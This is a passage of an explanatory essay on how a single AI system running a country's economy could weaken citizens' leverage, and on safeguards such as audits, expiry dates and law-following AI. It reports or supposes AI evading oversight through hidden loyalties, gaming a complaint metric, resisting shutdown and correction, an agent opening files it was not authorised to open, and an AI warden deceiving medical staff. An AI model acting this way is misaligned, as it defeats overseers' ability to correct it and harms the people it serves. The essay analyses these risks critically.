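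This is a story and not a forecast, and democracies already have some of these problems. But it shows how voters could choose freely between candidates and still have no say in the decisions that mattered most. 80,000 Hours suggests that voting might also matter less because AI could change things so fast that elections every few years would come too late to affect them.

The dependence argument suggests a third reason. A president who loses an election has to leave partly because officials and soldiers will start taking orders from the winner. If software does their work and obeys only its operator, the winner takes office only if the operator accepts the result.

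### What oil wealth can and can't show

No country has automated most of its work, so supporters of the dependence argument often compare the future with states funded by oil. Political scientists call these rentier states because their income comes from owning a resource rather than from taxing citizens' earnings. Such a government can pay its soldiers without taxing its people much.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the American political scientist Michael Ross analysed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep people content with low taxes and high spending, and they can afford stronger security forces. Oil wealth also brings few people into the industrial and service jobs where workers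 tend to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They argued that comparing countries is misleading, because oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, some as far back as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some evidence of the opposite.

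In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen re-examined that work and found that oil hindered moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil income that foreign companies had previously taken. If they are right, a valuable resource can free a government from needing its citizens' cooperation only if the government collects the money. A country whose AI profits went to a foreign company might have a weak government that still depended on its citizens.

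Oil money doesn't determine how rulers treat people, either. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, includes Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

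Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil-rich rulers spent money on welfare because rebels were trying to overthrow them, as in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Omanis got hospitals partly because a discontented population was dangerous to the sultan. This suggests that the threat of revolt can protect people even when the state hardly needs their work. A state would be most dangerous if AI both generated its revenue and prevented revolts.

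Being needed doesn't always help people, though. Slave owners depended on the work of people who had no rights. In the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have fewer rights than citizens and generally get much less from the state. Workers gain influence when they can collectively refuse to work and are hard to replace, so a high labour share doesn't prove that people have power.

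### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The oil studies don't show whether AI itself makes resistance less effective. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this more directly in *AI-tocracy*. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also identified 7,837 firms that made facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts between those firms and public security bodies among almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

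The four economists first asked whether unrest led local security agencies to buy facial recognition. Purchases rose substantially in the quarter after an episode of unrest. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so they also used rain and wind, which can affect whether people gather in the streets but give the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. When they used only the variation in unrest that came from the weather, they found similar increases in purchases.

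The economists then tested whether the technology reduced unrest by looking at what happened when the weather was favourable to it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. The more of it local security agencies had already acquired, the less unrest such weather led to. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which makes it less likely that places with more police AI were calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

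Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their staff did desk jobs. This fits the dependence argument, because a smaller force has fewer officers who might refuse an order. Two years after their first contract with an agency in a place with recent unrest, the firms that supplied the technology had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore helped pay for better AI, some of which the government could use against later unrest.

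The study covers one technology in a country that was already authoritarian, and it counts only unrest that journalists reported. Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers in other sources and argue that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. They also say AI isn't the main reason for China's political stability.

In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite widespread surveillance cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the virus was also becoming very hard to contain. Police later tracked down some of the protesters. So facial recognition may make protest riskier and less common without making it useless.

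### Can institutions outlast the need for people?

Drago and Laine suggest watching for when government revenues in rich countries start to look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, while the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. But this warning sign isn't reliable by itself, because Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when companies found the oil in 1969.

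Democracies have also kept rights after losing one of the reasons for granting them. Mass armies helped win ordinary men the vote, but Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away. Pensioners are an even better example. Most don't work, so they can't strike, but they vote in large numbers, and governments in rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on their pensions.

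In all these examples, the government still partly depends on its people. Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and its police are Norwegians who can refuse orders. Pensioners have children who work, and younger voters hope to draw a pension one day. Elections and courts can probably survive when people lose one kind of leverage over their government. Nobody knows whether they could survive if people lost every kind, especially if the system's operator could change the rules that elections and courts depend on.

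### Owning the machines

If human labour yields only 4% of a country's income, the other 96% goes to the owners of assets such as data centres and robots. Citizens could remain rich and important taxpayers if they owned those assets, but ownership is very unequal now. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, without redistribution, most income would go to owners of capital and land as labour's share shrank, and other people would find it increasingly hard to regain influence through work.

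Someone would therefore have to spread the ownership, probably while workers still had enough leverage to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state for this would only shift the problem, because the state would then have economic power over people who no longer had any over it. *Position* urges governments to pass its proposed tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, but a government that raised a lot of money this way would depend even less on what its citizens earned.

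Shares also protect people less than labour does. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar pointed out that a government can lock workers up but can't seize their ability to work. A share in a data centre is an entry in a register that the single system would keep. The packer's shares would give her some independence only if she could prove she owned them to a court that didn't rely on the operator's records.

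### Could people win power back?

A government that no longer needed its people wouldn't necessarily keep its power forever. Sienicki and Sienicki's point that permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence applies here too. The dependence argument is mainly about how people could lose control, and the evidence from oil and facial recognition does little to show whether the loss would last.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful regimes in the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs, because they still relied on human beings, whereas a fully automated state could fail its people indefinitely. But this requires nearly complete automation, and forecasts of when that might happen vary enormously. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating all occupations only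 by 2116. AI has improved a lot since that survey, so neither date is a good guide, and the gap between them suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

Hadshar expects permanence partly because a single world power would lack the rivals that, she told Qureshi, helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Several powers might also use AI to keep the world permanently divided between them, though she said it wasn't clear that this would be technically possible. But one country with a single AI system would still have rivals, which could outperform it, shelter its exiles or show its people a better way to live.

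She also thought AI might help large numbers of people coordinate, and could make the majority more powerful than ever. The packer's colleagues could use AI to organise a boycott even if robots had taken their jobs. But they would need a tool that didn't report to the operator, and enough money of their own for the boycott to matter.

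## Who would control the system: its operator, its maker or the system itself?

The argument so far assumes that the system does what its operator wants. But the company that trained it might have more influence over it than the operator does, or the system might pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, someone who gives orders but doesn't get the results isn't in control. They also point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, so a country could have a system that nobody controls.

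Suppose the head of government reads the packer's petition, agrees with it and tells the system to restore the old pay rule, but a month later the packer's pay hasn't changed. An aide may have quietly told the system to keep labour costs down. The maker may have trained it to put savings first. Or the system may have learned to avoid reversing its own decisions, though nobody intended that. The packer's payslip would look the same in each case, so investigators would need other evidence to find out who is in control.

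### Choosing the goal

A market has no stated goal. Parson explains that defenders of markets assume people's purchases show what is good for them, and call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This lets them avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but it also leaves them unable to say how much inequality is acceptable. Parliaments often leave such questions open too, by passing laws with vague words like "fair" that members can interpret differently.

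Max, Parson's imagined AI, could avoid some of these questions if it only corrected for problems such as pollution and monopoly. It could then split the remaining gain from each sale equally between buyer and seller. But if it treated poor buyers differently from rich ones, somebody would have to tell it how much the difference matters.

Parson suggests that four numbers might roughly define the system's goal: how much to favour people who are worse off, how much the future counts, how cautious to be about risk, and how much consumption matters compared with things like a clean environment.

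A small change in how the system weighs gains and losses could have large effects. Economists often weight an extra unit of income by dividing it by the person's income raised to a power, η (eta), which measures aversion to inequality. Suppose a new pay rule gives a packer on 20,000 a year an extra 100 and costs a manager on 80,000 a year 300. Because the manager earns four times as much, the packer's gain counts as 100 × 4^η against the manager's loss of 300. If η is 0.7, her gain is worth 264 and the system rejects the rule. If η is 0.9, her gain is worth 348 and the system adopts the rule, along with similar ones across the country.

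How much weight the system gives the future matters just as much. A flood barrier that prevents 100 million of damage 50 years from now is worth about 61 million today if the system discounts the future by 1% a year, but only about 9 million at 5%. If the barrier costs 30 million, the system would build it at the 1% rate but not at 5%.

Parson thinks the four numbers must be set democratically. A legislature could set them, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could decide. Voters rarely get such a clear choice about basic values, so this is one of the more attractive parts of his proposal.

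But he also considers capture the biggest risk in setting the goal. If a country's sales total 2 trillion a year, diverting one ten-thousandth of that would yield 200 million, and the system's apparent neutrality could hide the theft. The four numbers offer some protection because they are too general to favour a single firm. However, getting from those numbers to the price of flour takes many technical steps, such as estimating the damage to a river, and few people could check them.

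The system also needs some idea of what is good for each person, which purchases alone don't show. For example, Max could discourage heavy drinking by raising the price of a third drink. To stop Max from imposing someone else's idea of a good life, Parson imagines a personal AI assistant that learns what its user really values and passes on only what Max needs to set prices.

He worries that it would be a small step from pricing pollution to rewarding "conformity, docility, piety, or obedience to current political authorities". Instead of banning the packer's petition, the operator could add 2% to the rent of everyone who signed it and say that people were still free to sign.

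An auditor could look for this by recalculating a sample of rents from the published goal. If signers paid more than the goal implied, the system would be following another instruction or making a mistake. A record of who changed its instructions could then show whether the operator was responsible, provided the operator couldn't edit the record.

### What frightened people tell the operator

An operator who chooses the system's goal still needs accurate information to achieve it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may mislead authoritarian rulers. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from voters, journalists and opponents. But people who fear their government hide their complaints, and officials make their figures look better than they are because they fear their superiors. Software trained on that information may repeat the ruler's beliefs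 back to him and make them seem mathematically precise.

Suppose 40% of packers dislike the new pay rule and one in ten of them dares to complain. The system records a complaint rate of 4%. A year later 80% dislike the rule, but after several dismissals only one in twenty of them complains. The rate is still 4%, so the operator sees no change although discontent has doubled.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, called the 2022 essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and reported a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score how politically sensitive a post is. He found that self-censorship left gaps in what such software could learn, which made it worse at recognising what people might say in a crisis.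 Adding more posts from the same source barely helped.

Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the software significantly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests that authoritarian governments might turn to foreign data to make up for what their own citizens won't say. A ruler may therefore depend on freer countries for information about his own. Foreign data is only a partial remedy, because people abroad have different complaints. It wouldn't show the operator, for example, what packers in one warehouse thought of their pay.

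Yang tested censorship software, not a system that runs an economy, so his results support only part of the argument. In a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he claims more generally that greater repression leaves less useful information for training AI.

Officials can also use a system for their own purposes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a 2022 case in the Chinese province of Henan, where bank customers who had lost access to their savings planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' pandemic health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. The codes were meant to control a disease, but officials well below the national leadership could use them to protect themselves. If the single system had thousands of local users, its operator might not know about every such order.

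A formal model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* suggests how repression can make a ruler's decisions worse. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he loses power. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they give him worse advice. An AI adviser that was both loyal and competent could weaken this effect, but it would still rely on figures supplied by frightened people.

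The operator would have other information that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Payroll records show what the packer earns, and a door sensor shows when she leaves. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* says that surveillance in Xinjiang works as intended, and that such technology has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people well in controlled settings. They argue that it is far less reliable at predicting who in a whole population will become a threat, and that better AI can't remove the trade-off between missing opponents and flagging innocent people. Any imperfect test has that trade-off, but a better test can reduce both errors at once.

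So the operator would probably know much more about what people did than about what they thought. It could easily punish the packer and still be surprised by a revolt. Comparing the system's reports with a survey whose respondents the operator couldn't identify or punish would show how badly the operator was misinformed. The operator might have good reason to want such a survey but also to fear publishing the results.

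### Values that come with the software

Most governments can't train a leading AI model, so they have to buy or rent one. Its developer has already decided which requests it should refuse, which views it should treat as reasonable and how it should discuss sensitive subjects. This moves authority over values from elected officials to the few people who make these decisions, a shift that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "normative centralization."

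Suppose the maker trained its model to avoid taking sides in workplace disputes. The labour ministry asks the model to summarise the packer's petition, and it gives the employer's denial as much space as the workers' evidence, even though the evidence is strong. The minister decides to do nothing. No voter or official chose this way of treating complaints, and the maker may never have thought about warehouse pay.

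A government would usually notice if a foreign supplier cut off its computer chips or cloud services. The influence of training is harder to notice because the model keeps working. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that this influence needn't involve a fault. The model may be following its developer's rules exactly, and those rules may differ from what the country would have chosen.

A ministry can change some of this behaviour by adding its own instructions or training the model further. It can also use an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify. Developers have trained models on rules drafted by representative members of the public. These models did about as well on safety measures as a developer's own version and showed less bias. But a country that modifies a model still needs scarce hardware, and officials tend to accept the supplier's standard version because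 it comes with support and guarantees. Somebody also has to decide whose values should replace the developer's.

The maker could also have more direct power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) imagines AI companies becoming so important that they could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical software. He considers this unlikely but potentially catastrophic. If robots had replaced most workers, the power to stop the economy would have passed from workers to the supplier, and the government might have to negotiate with an unelected company.

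The maker's influence would also depend on how the country came to adopt the system. Parson considers three routes. A government could adopt Max everywhere at once, but he thinks this very unlikely without a severe economic crisis, because people would want proof that it worked and no one would have tried it yet. Max could start in a small community or in state-owned companies and spread if it did well. Or a few private companies could come to run most of the economy with AI, and a government could then take over their systems.

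If the government took over a company's AI system, the software might still reflect the purpose it was built for. Parson points out that a private company has no need to measure people's well-being or the full cost of its pollution, so its system may not be able to. The government would then own the system but still depend on its makers' choices about what to measure.

A government could test for the maker's influence by giving models from several companies the same instructions and the same thousand benefit claims. If one model rejected claims that the others approved, its training would be the likely reason. If the models agreed, that would be weaker evidence that the maker had no influence, because companies use similar data and methods. The government could also test how much it depends on the maker by trying to run the system for six months without the maker's help.

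### Hidden loyalty

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves somebody other than its apparent operator. Unlike the influence of a developer's general values, a hidden loyalty is deliberate and favours a particular person or group. The maker's leaders, a single employee, a foreign government or an official who has since left office could be responsible for it. The system might do its ordinary work well and favour that person or group only in a few important decisions.

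Ordinary testing could easily miss a hidden loyalty. If the system acts on it in one decision in a million, an inspector who checks 10,000 decisions at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing an example. Yet a system that makes a million decisions a day would act on that loyalty about once a day.

Asking the system wouldn't settle who controls it, because its explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that trade secrets may prevent inspectors from examining the model or its training data.

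Inspectors could learn more from complete training records, from employees willing to talk, or from a pattern of decisions that repeatedly helped someone not named in the system's instructions. Such a pattern could also have an innocent cause. If one landlord often won disputes with tenants, he might have paid to have the system favour him, or he might keep better records.

### Aims that nobody chose

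Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding good results during training, rather than by writing the aims out line by line. The training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. Suppose they reward the single system for reducing complaints about pay. It could raise wages, but lengthening the complaints form might work just as well and cost less. The system might learn to lengthen forms, although neither the operator nor the maker wanted that.

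This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People can usually correct such a mistake if they notice it. It would be much more dangerous if training produced a lasting aim that the system pursued across many tasks. A system can usually achieve more of almost any aim if it stays switched on, keeps its access to money and data, and prevents people from changing the aim, so it could resist control without being conscious or hating anyone. If it could also change the law, it could repeal the rule that let officials switch it off. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce lasting aims of this kind.

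Two events in 2026 show a milder problem, in which AI goes beyond what people have authorised. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

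These cases are far from an AI running a country. The agent opened files on one portal, which alone doesn't show whether it had a lasting aim or took a bad shortcut in an ordinary task. To rule a country, a system would have to control money, work and law for years and keep people from taking that control back. OpenAI could still decide not to release its model, so the maker controlled that system.

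They do show that a developer can't assume a capable model will respect its limits. The single system would have fewer limits to break, because it would already be authorised to read the packer's medical file and to change her pay in almost any way.

The evidence that the system had an aim nobody chose would be stronger if it pursued the same end in many different settings, without the operator or the maker having asked it to, and continued after people tried to correct it. Even then, investigators might struggle to rule out a hidden loyalty, because the aim might serve somebody they haven't identified.

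### One error in every workplace

A shared system can also fail everywhere at once, whoever controls it. Suppose five warehouses each make their own hiring decisions, and each wrongly rejects a good packer 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use one system that is just as accurate but gives the same answer about her each time, the chance is 1 in 10, because she can't escape its mistake by applying somewhere else.

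Someone who broke into one warehouse's computer could change the pay there, but breaking into the single system could give them the operator's power over the whole country. They might prefer to use that power secretly.

Supporters of a single system can reply that it would be easier to protect. A country could put its best security engineers on one system, while small offices often run old software that nobody has time to update. The table uses invented numbers to compare ten regional systems with one national system.

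| | Ten separate systems | One system | One better-protected system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given system fails | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of regions affected per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance that all ten regions fail together | Almost zero | 1% | 0.1% |

If better protection cuts the risk by nine-tenths, the single system does less harm on average. But it still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing everywhere, and then no region can help another. Attackers would also have more reason to spend years trying to break into it. The figure of almost zero for the ten systems assumes that they fail independently. If all ten ran the same model, one flaw could bring them all down.

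A single system could also be easier to correct, because one repair reaches every office. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The government suspended the cards' digital certificates that November, and people could renew them online. But a bad update spreads just as quickly. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but some airlines and hospitals took days to recover because staff had to repair many machines by hand.

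The case for a single system is therefore strongest for technical faults that everybody can see and wants to fix. A crashed payroll system gets attention within hours, but an error that underpays older packers by 3% could last for years, especially if the system also produced the wage figures that would reveal it. In the Estonian case, the researchers who found the flaw were based mainly at a Czech university and didn't need the Estonian government's permission to look for it.

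## Which safeguards could keep it answerable, and how have they worked so far?

The researchers who found the flaw in Estonia's identity cards could report it even if the Estonian government objected. Safeguards for the single system would have to ensure that some people could still report its flaws against the operator's wishes. The value of each safeguard depends on what harm it would prevent and whether the operator could repeal or ignore it.

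### Limits on what the system may know

In 1982 the West German parliament passed a law for a census the following spring. The law also let town halls use people's answers to correct their population registers and let other authorities receive some of the data. Citizens protested and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended the census two weeks before it was due. On 15 December 1983 the court struck down the data transfers but allowed the count itself, which took place under a new law in 1987.

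The court held that people have a right, in principle, to decide who may know and use their personal data. It reasoned that people who expect the state to record their part in a meeting or a citizens' initiative may stay away, which harms democracy as well as them. The packer's petition is one such case. The right would prevent the state from using her wage records for an unrelated purpose unless a clear law justified it.

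A German government couldn't easily repeal this right, because the court derived it partly from human dignity, which the constitution puts beyond amendment. But parliament can weaken it. In 1983 the judges warned against a single personal number that would link all the state's files. In 2021 parliament passed a law to add the tax number to about fifty registers, so that people wouldn't have to submit the same documents repeatedly. Critics consider this unconstitutional, and the court can still rule on it, but the court couldn't restrain an operator who controlled its judges.

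The US Privacy Act of 1974 is easier to get around. Each agency writes its own list of "routine uses", the purposes for which it may share records, which must be compatible with the reason it collected them. It must publish each addition and allow 30 days for comments, but it doesn't need approval from Congress or a judge. Courts can reject an incompatible use, though they haven't yet settled the main dispute over the recent linking of federal files.

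The Act also offers little compensation. The Social Security Administration gave transport investigators records revealing that a pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had HIV. He sued, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act didn't entitle him to damages for distress. If the same law covered the packer's medical file and the operator leaked it, she would have to prove that the leak had cost her money to get damages.

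Estonia relies more on technology. When one agency queries another's register over X-Road, each agency's server keeps a signed, time-stamped record of the exchange, so an official who deletes one copy leaves the other. Residents can see many of these queries online, and the data protection authority has fined officials who looked people up without a good reason.

This works well against a nosy police officer. It would work less well against the single system, because one operator would command both of the agencies that kept the copies. The list of queries could also become useless even if nobody deleted it. If the system read the packer's file 300 times a day to set her shifts, pay and taxes, her list would grow by almost 110,000 entries a year, and she couldn't pick out the query that connected her to the petition.

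### Limits on what the system may decide

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations may use such decisions only if they need them for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

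In 2023 the EU's top court rejected a German credit agency's argument that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, an employer that almost always followed the single system's advice to dismiss people couldn't escape Article 22 by calling it advice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make the contract exception easier to use.

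The exception for decisions authorised by law is a larger gap here, because an operator who wrote national law could authorise the system to dismiss people. The law would still have to include suitable protection for their rights, and the EU's court could find that protection inadequate.

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by governments and companies since February 2025. The ban covers AI that rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Raising people's rent because they signed a petition would probably break the ban, but paying a packer less because she packed fewer boxes probably wouldn't. An amending law of July 2026 delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The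 National Law Review, 2026).

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security. Both provisions would help a government that ran the system itself.

No member state can repeal these rules alone, and the EU can make it expensive to ignore its court. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that threatened judges' independence. Poland didn't pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds, and in 2022 Poland replaced the chamber. People in EU countries can therefore get help from institutions that their own government doesn't control, but only while that government wants to remain a member. The packer would have no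 such help in a country outside the EU.

### Robodebt: a false debt from correct figures

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2016, a government scheme called Robodebt used tax office records of people's yearly income, divided the total by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims a fortnightly benefit of $500, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. She is entitled to the full benefit. But the calculation averages her income over the year to $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by $450. It therefore produces a debt of $5,850 that she doesn't owe, although both the tax office and the welfare office have correct figures.

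She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against it. The government didn't appeal but kept using the method, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, few people heard about Carney's. The government didn't renew his appointment when it ended later that year. Only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato had gone to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, did the government admit that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Refunds followed in 2020, and a royal commission reported in July 2023. In September 2025 the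 government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office helps parents pay for childcare. For years it reclaimed a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used software to pick out risky applications, and the software gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many went deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

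In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly, and her superiors set the memo aside. The same year, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 families. But until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the practice of reclaiming everything.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez fought case after case for parents. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws investigated with help from inside the tax office, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, questioned ministers for years. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

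### The judgment against SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch system that linked up to 17 kinds of data, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education and debts, to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers took the state to court. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had disclosed so little about the risk model that neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal.

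The case was unusual because the judges stopped the system without proof that it had harmed a particular person. They also relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch parliament couldn't rewrite. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to strike down acts of parliament as unconstitutional, but lets them set aside acts that conflict with certain treaties. Parliament could still pass new laws, and in 2024 it approved wider data sharing between public bodies and some private ones, in a law that critics called "Super SyRI".

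### Who would still be independent?

| Case | Who exposed or stopped it | What they relied on | Their position under the single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients, a tribunal member, legal-aid lawyers and a court | Payslips, bank records and an existing benefits law | The system would hold the records and could change the law |
| Childcare benefits | A lawyer, journalists, officials and members of parliament | Jobs outside the tax office, and sources inside it | The system would set their pay and could trace their sources |
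| SyRI | Civil-rights groups, a union, two writers and a court | A treaty | The treaty would remain, but only a foreign court could apply it independently |

The cases also suggest that one independent body isn't enough. The Dutch administrative court was independent and still got the law wrong for years. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and didn't expose its illegality, partly because officials misled his office. In both countries the victims eventually won because they could turn to somebody else. A country would take a serious risk if it kept one independent court and put everything else under the single system.

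People also correct an error faster when they can see that it affects others. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) discusses an algorithm that the British government used to award school grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools because of those schools' past results. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days later. Robodebt sent its demands to people one at a time, so each could think the mistake was their own.

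### Separate systems, expiry dates and auditors

*The Digital Gorilla* starts from the view that some AI systems now hold power much as states, companies and citizens do, though it doesn't claim that AI is a person. It argues that a constitution should stop any of these four from dominating the others. The paper suggests that the state and the public should have AI capabilities of their own, so that neither depends entirely on companies. It would also ban AI from some decisions altogether, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, and let local communities refuse a system.

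A stricter version of this idea would give the government, parliament, courts and citizens separate AI systems. Parliament's system could recalculate the packers' wages, the court's could look for a pattern among dismissed workers, and the packer's own system could draft her appeal. This would help catch errors and abuses that people would never have time to find.

But the courts' and citizens' systems need to use different models from the government's. Copies of one model would share its mistakes, like the five warehouses with one hiring system, so they might accept the same bad reasoning. The checkers also need their own access to records, and money and hardware that the operator can't cut off. Dividing the system this way prevents the problem, but the country would no longer have a single system.

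Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues admit that dividing power has drawbacks. Committees may multiply while decisions stall, and an emergency may call for temporary central control. They therefore also propose expiry dates for an AI system's authority, which would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

An expiry date means the operator needs a majority to keep its power, rather than its opponents needing one to take it away. If parliament gave the system power over wages for two years, for example, that power would lapse unless parliament voted to renew it. Most of Britain's emergency pandemic law lapsed in this way in March 2022. But renewal can become a habit. American presidents have renewed a state of emergency over Iran every year since 1979. An expiry date also restrains an operator only if the people who vote on renewal can safely say no. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire on 1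 April 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained no opposition and extended it.

The third proposal is for independent auditors who can demand documents and impose penalties. This would fix a weakness in the Dutch and Australian cases, where officials kept damaging legal advice to themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* compares these auditors to the inspectors general who investigate American government agencies. An operator could get rid of the auditors, as President Trump did when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once in January 2025, although the law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Auditors would be harder to remove if parliament or a court appointed and paid them, and only that body could dismiss them.

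### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

All these safeguards depend on people outside the system, but limits could also be built into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should serve their users only within the law, especially in government. If a minister ordered such an agent to open the packer's medical file illegally, it would refuse. Soldiers' duty to disobey some unlawful orders is a precedent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary, stresses that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others remain accountable for breaking the law.

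The four lawyers call an AI that obeys its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman". They compare it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys a law only if the likely penalty outweighs what he would gain by breaking it. A human official who thinks this way still fears prison, but an AI henchman can't be imprisoned, so its main reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble.

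Replacing an official with software can leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible, as an invented prison case illustrates. A prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights law, but he can't sue an AI warden that did the same thing, because the law applies only to a "person". The medical staff aren't liable because the AI deceived them, and in a state with strong legal immunity he can't sue the government either.

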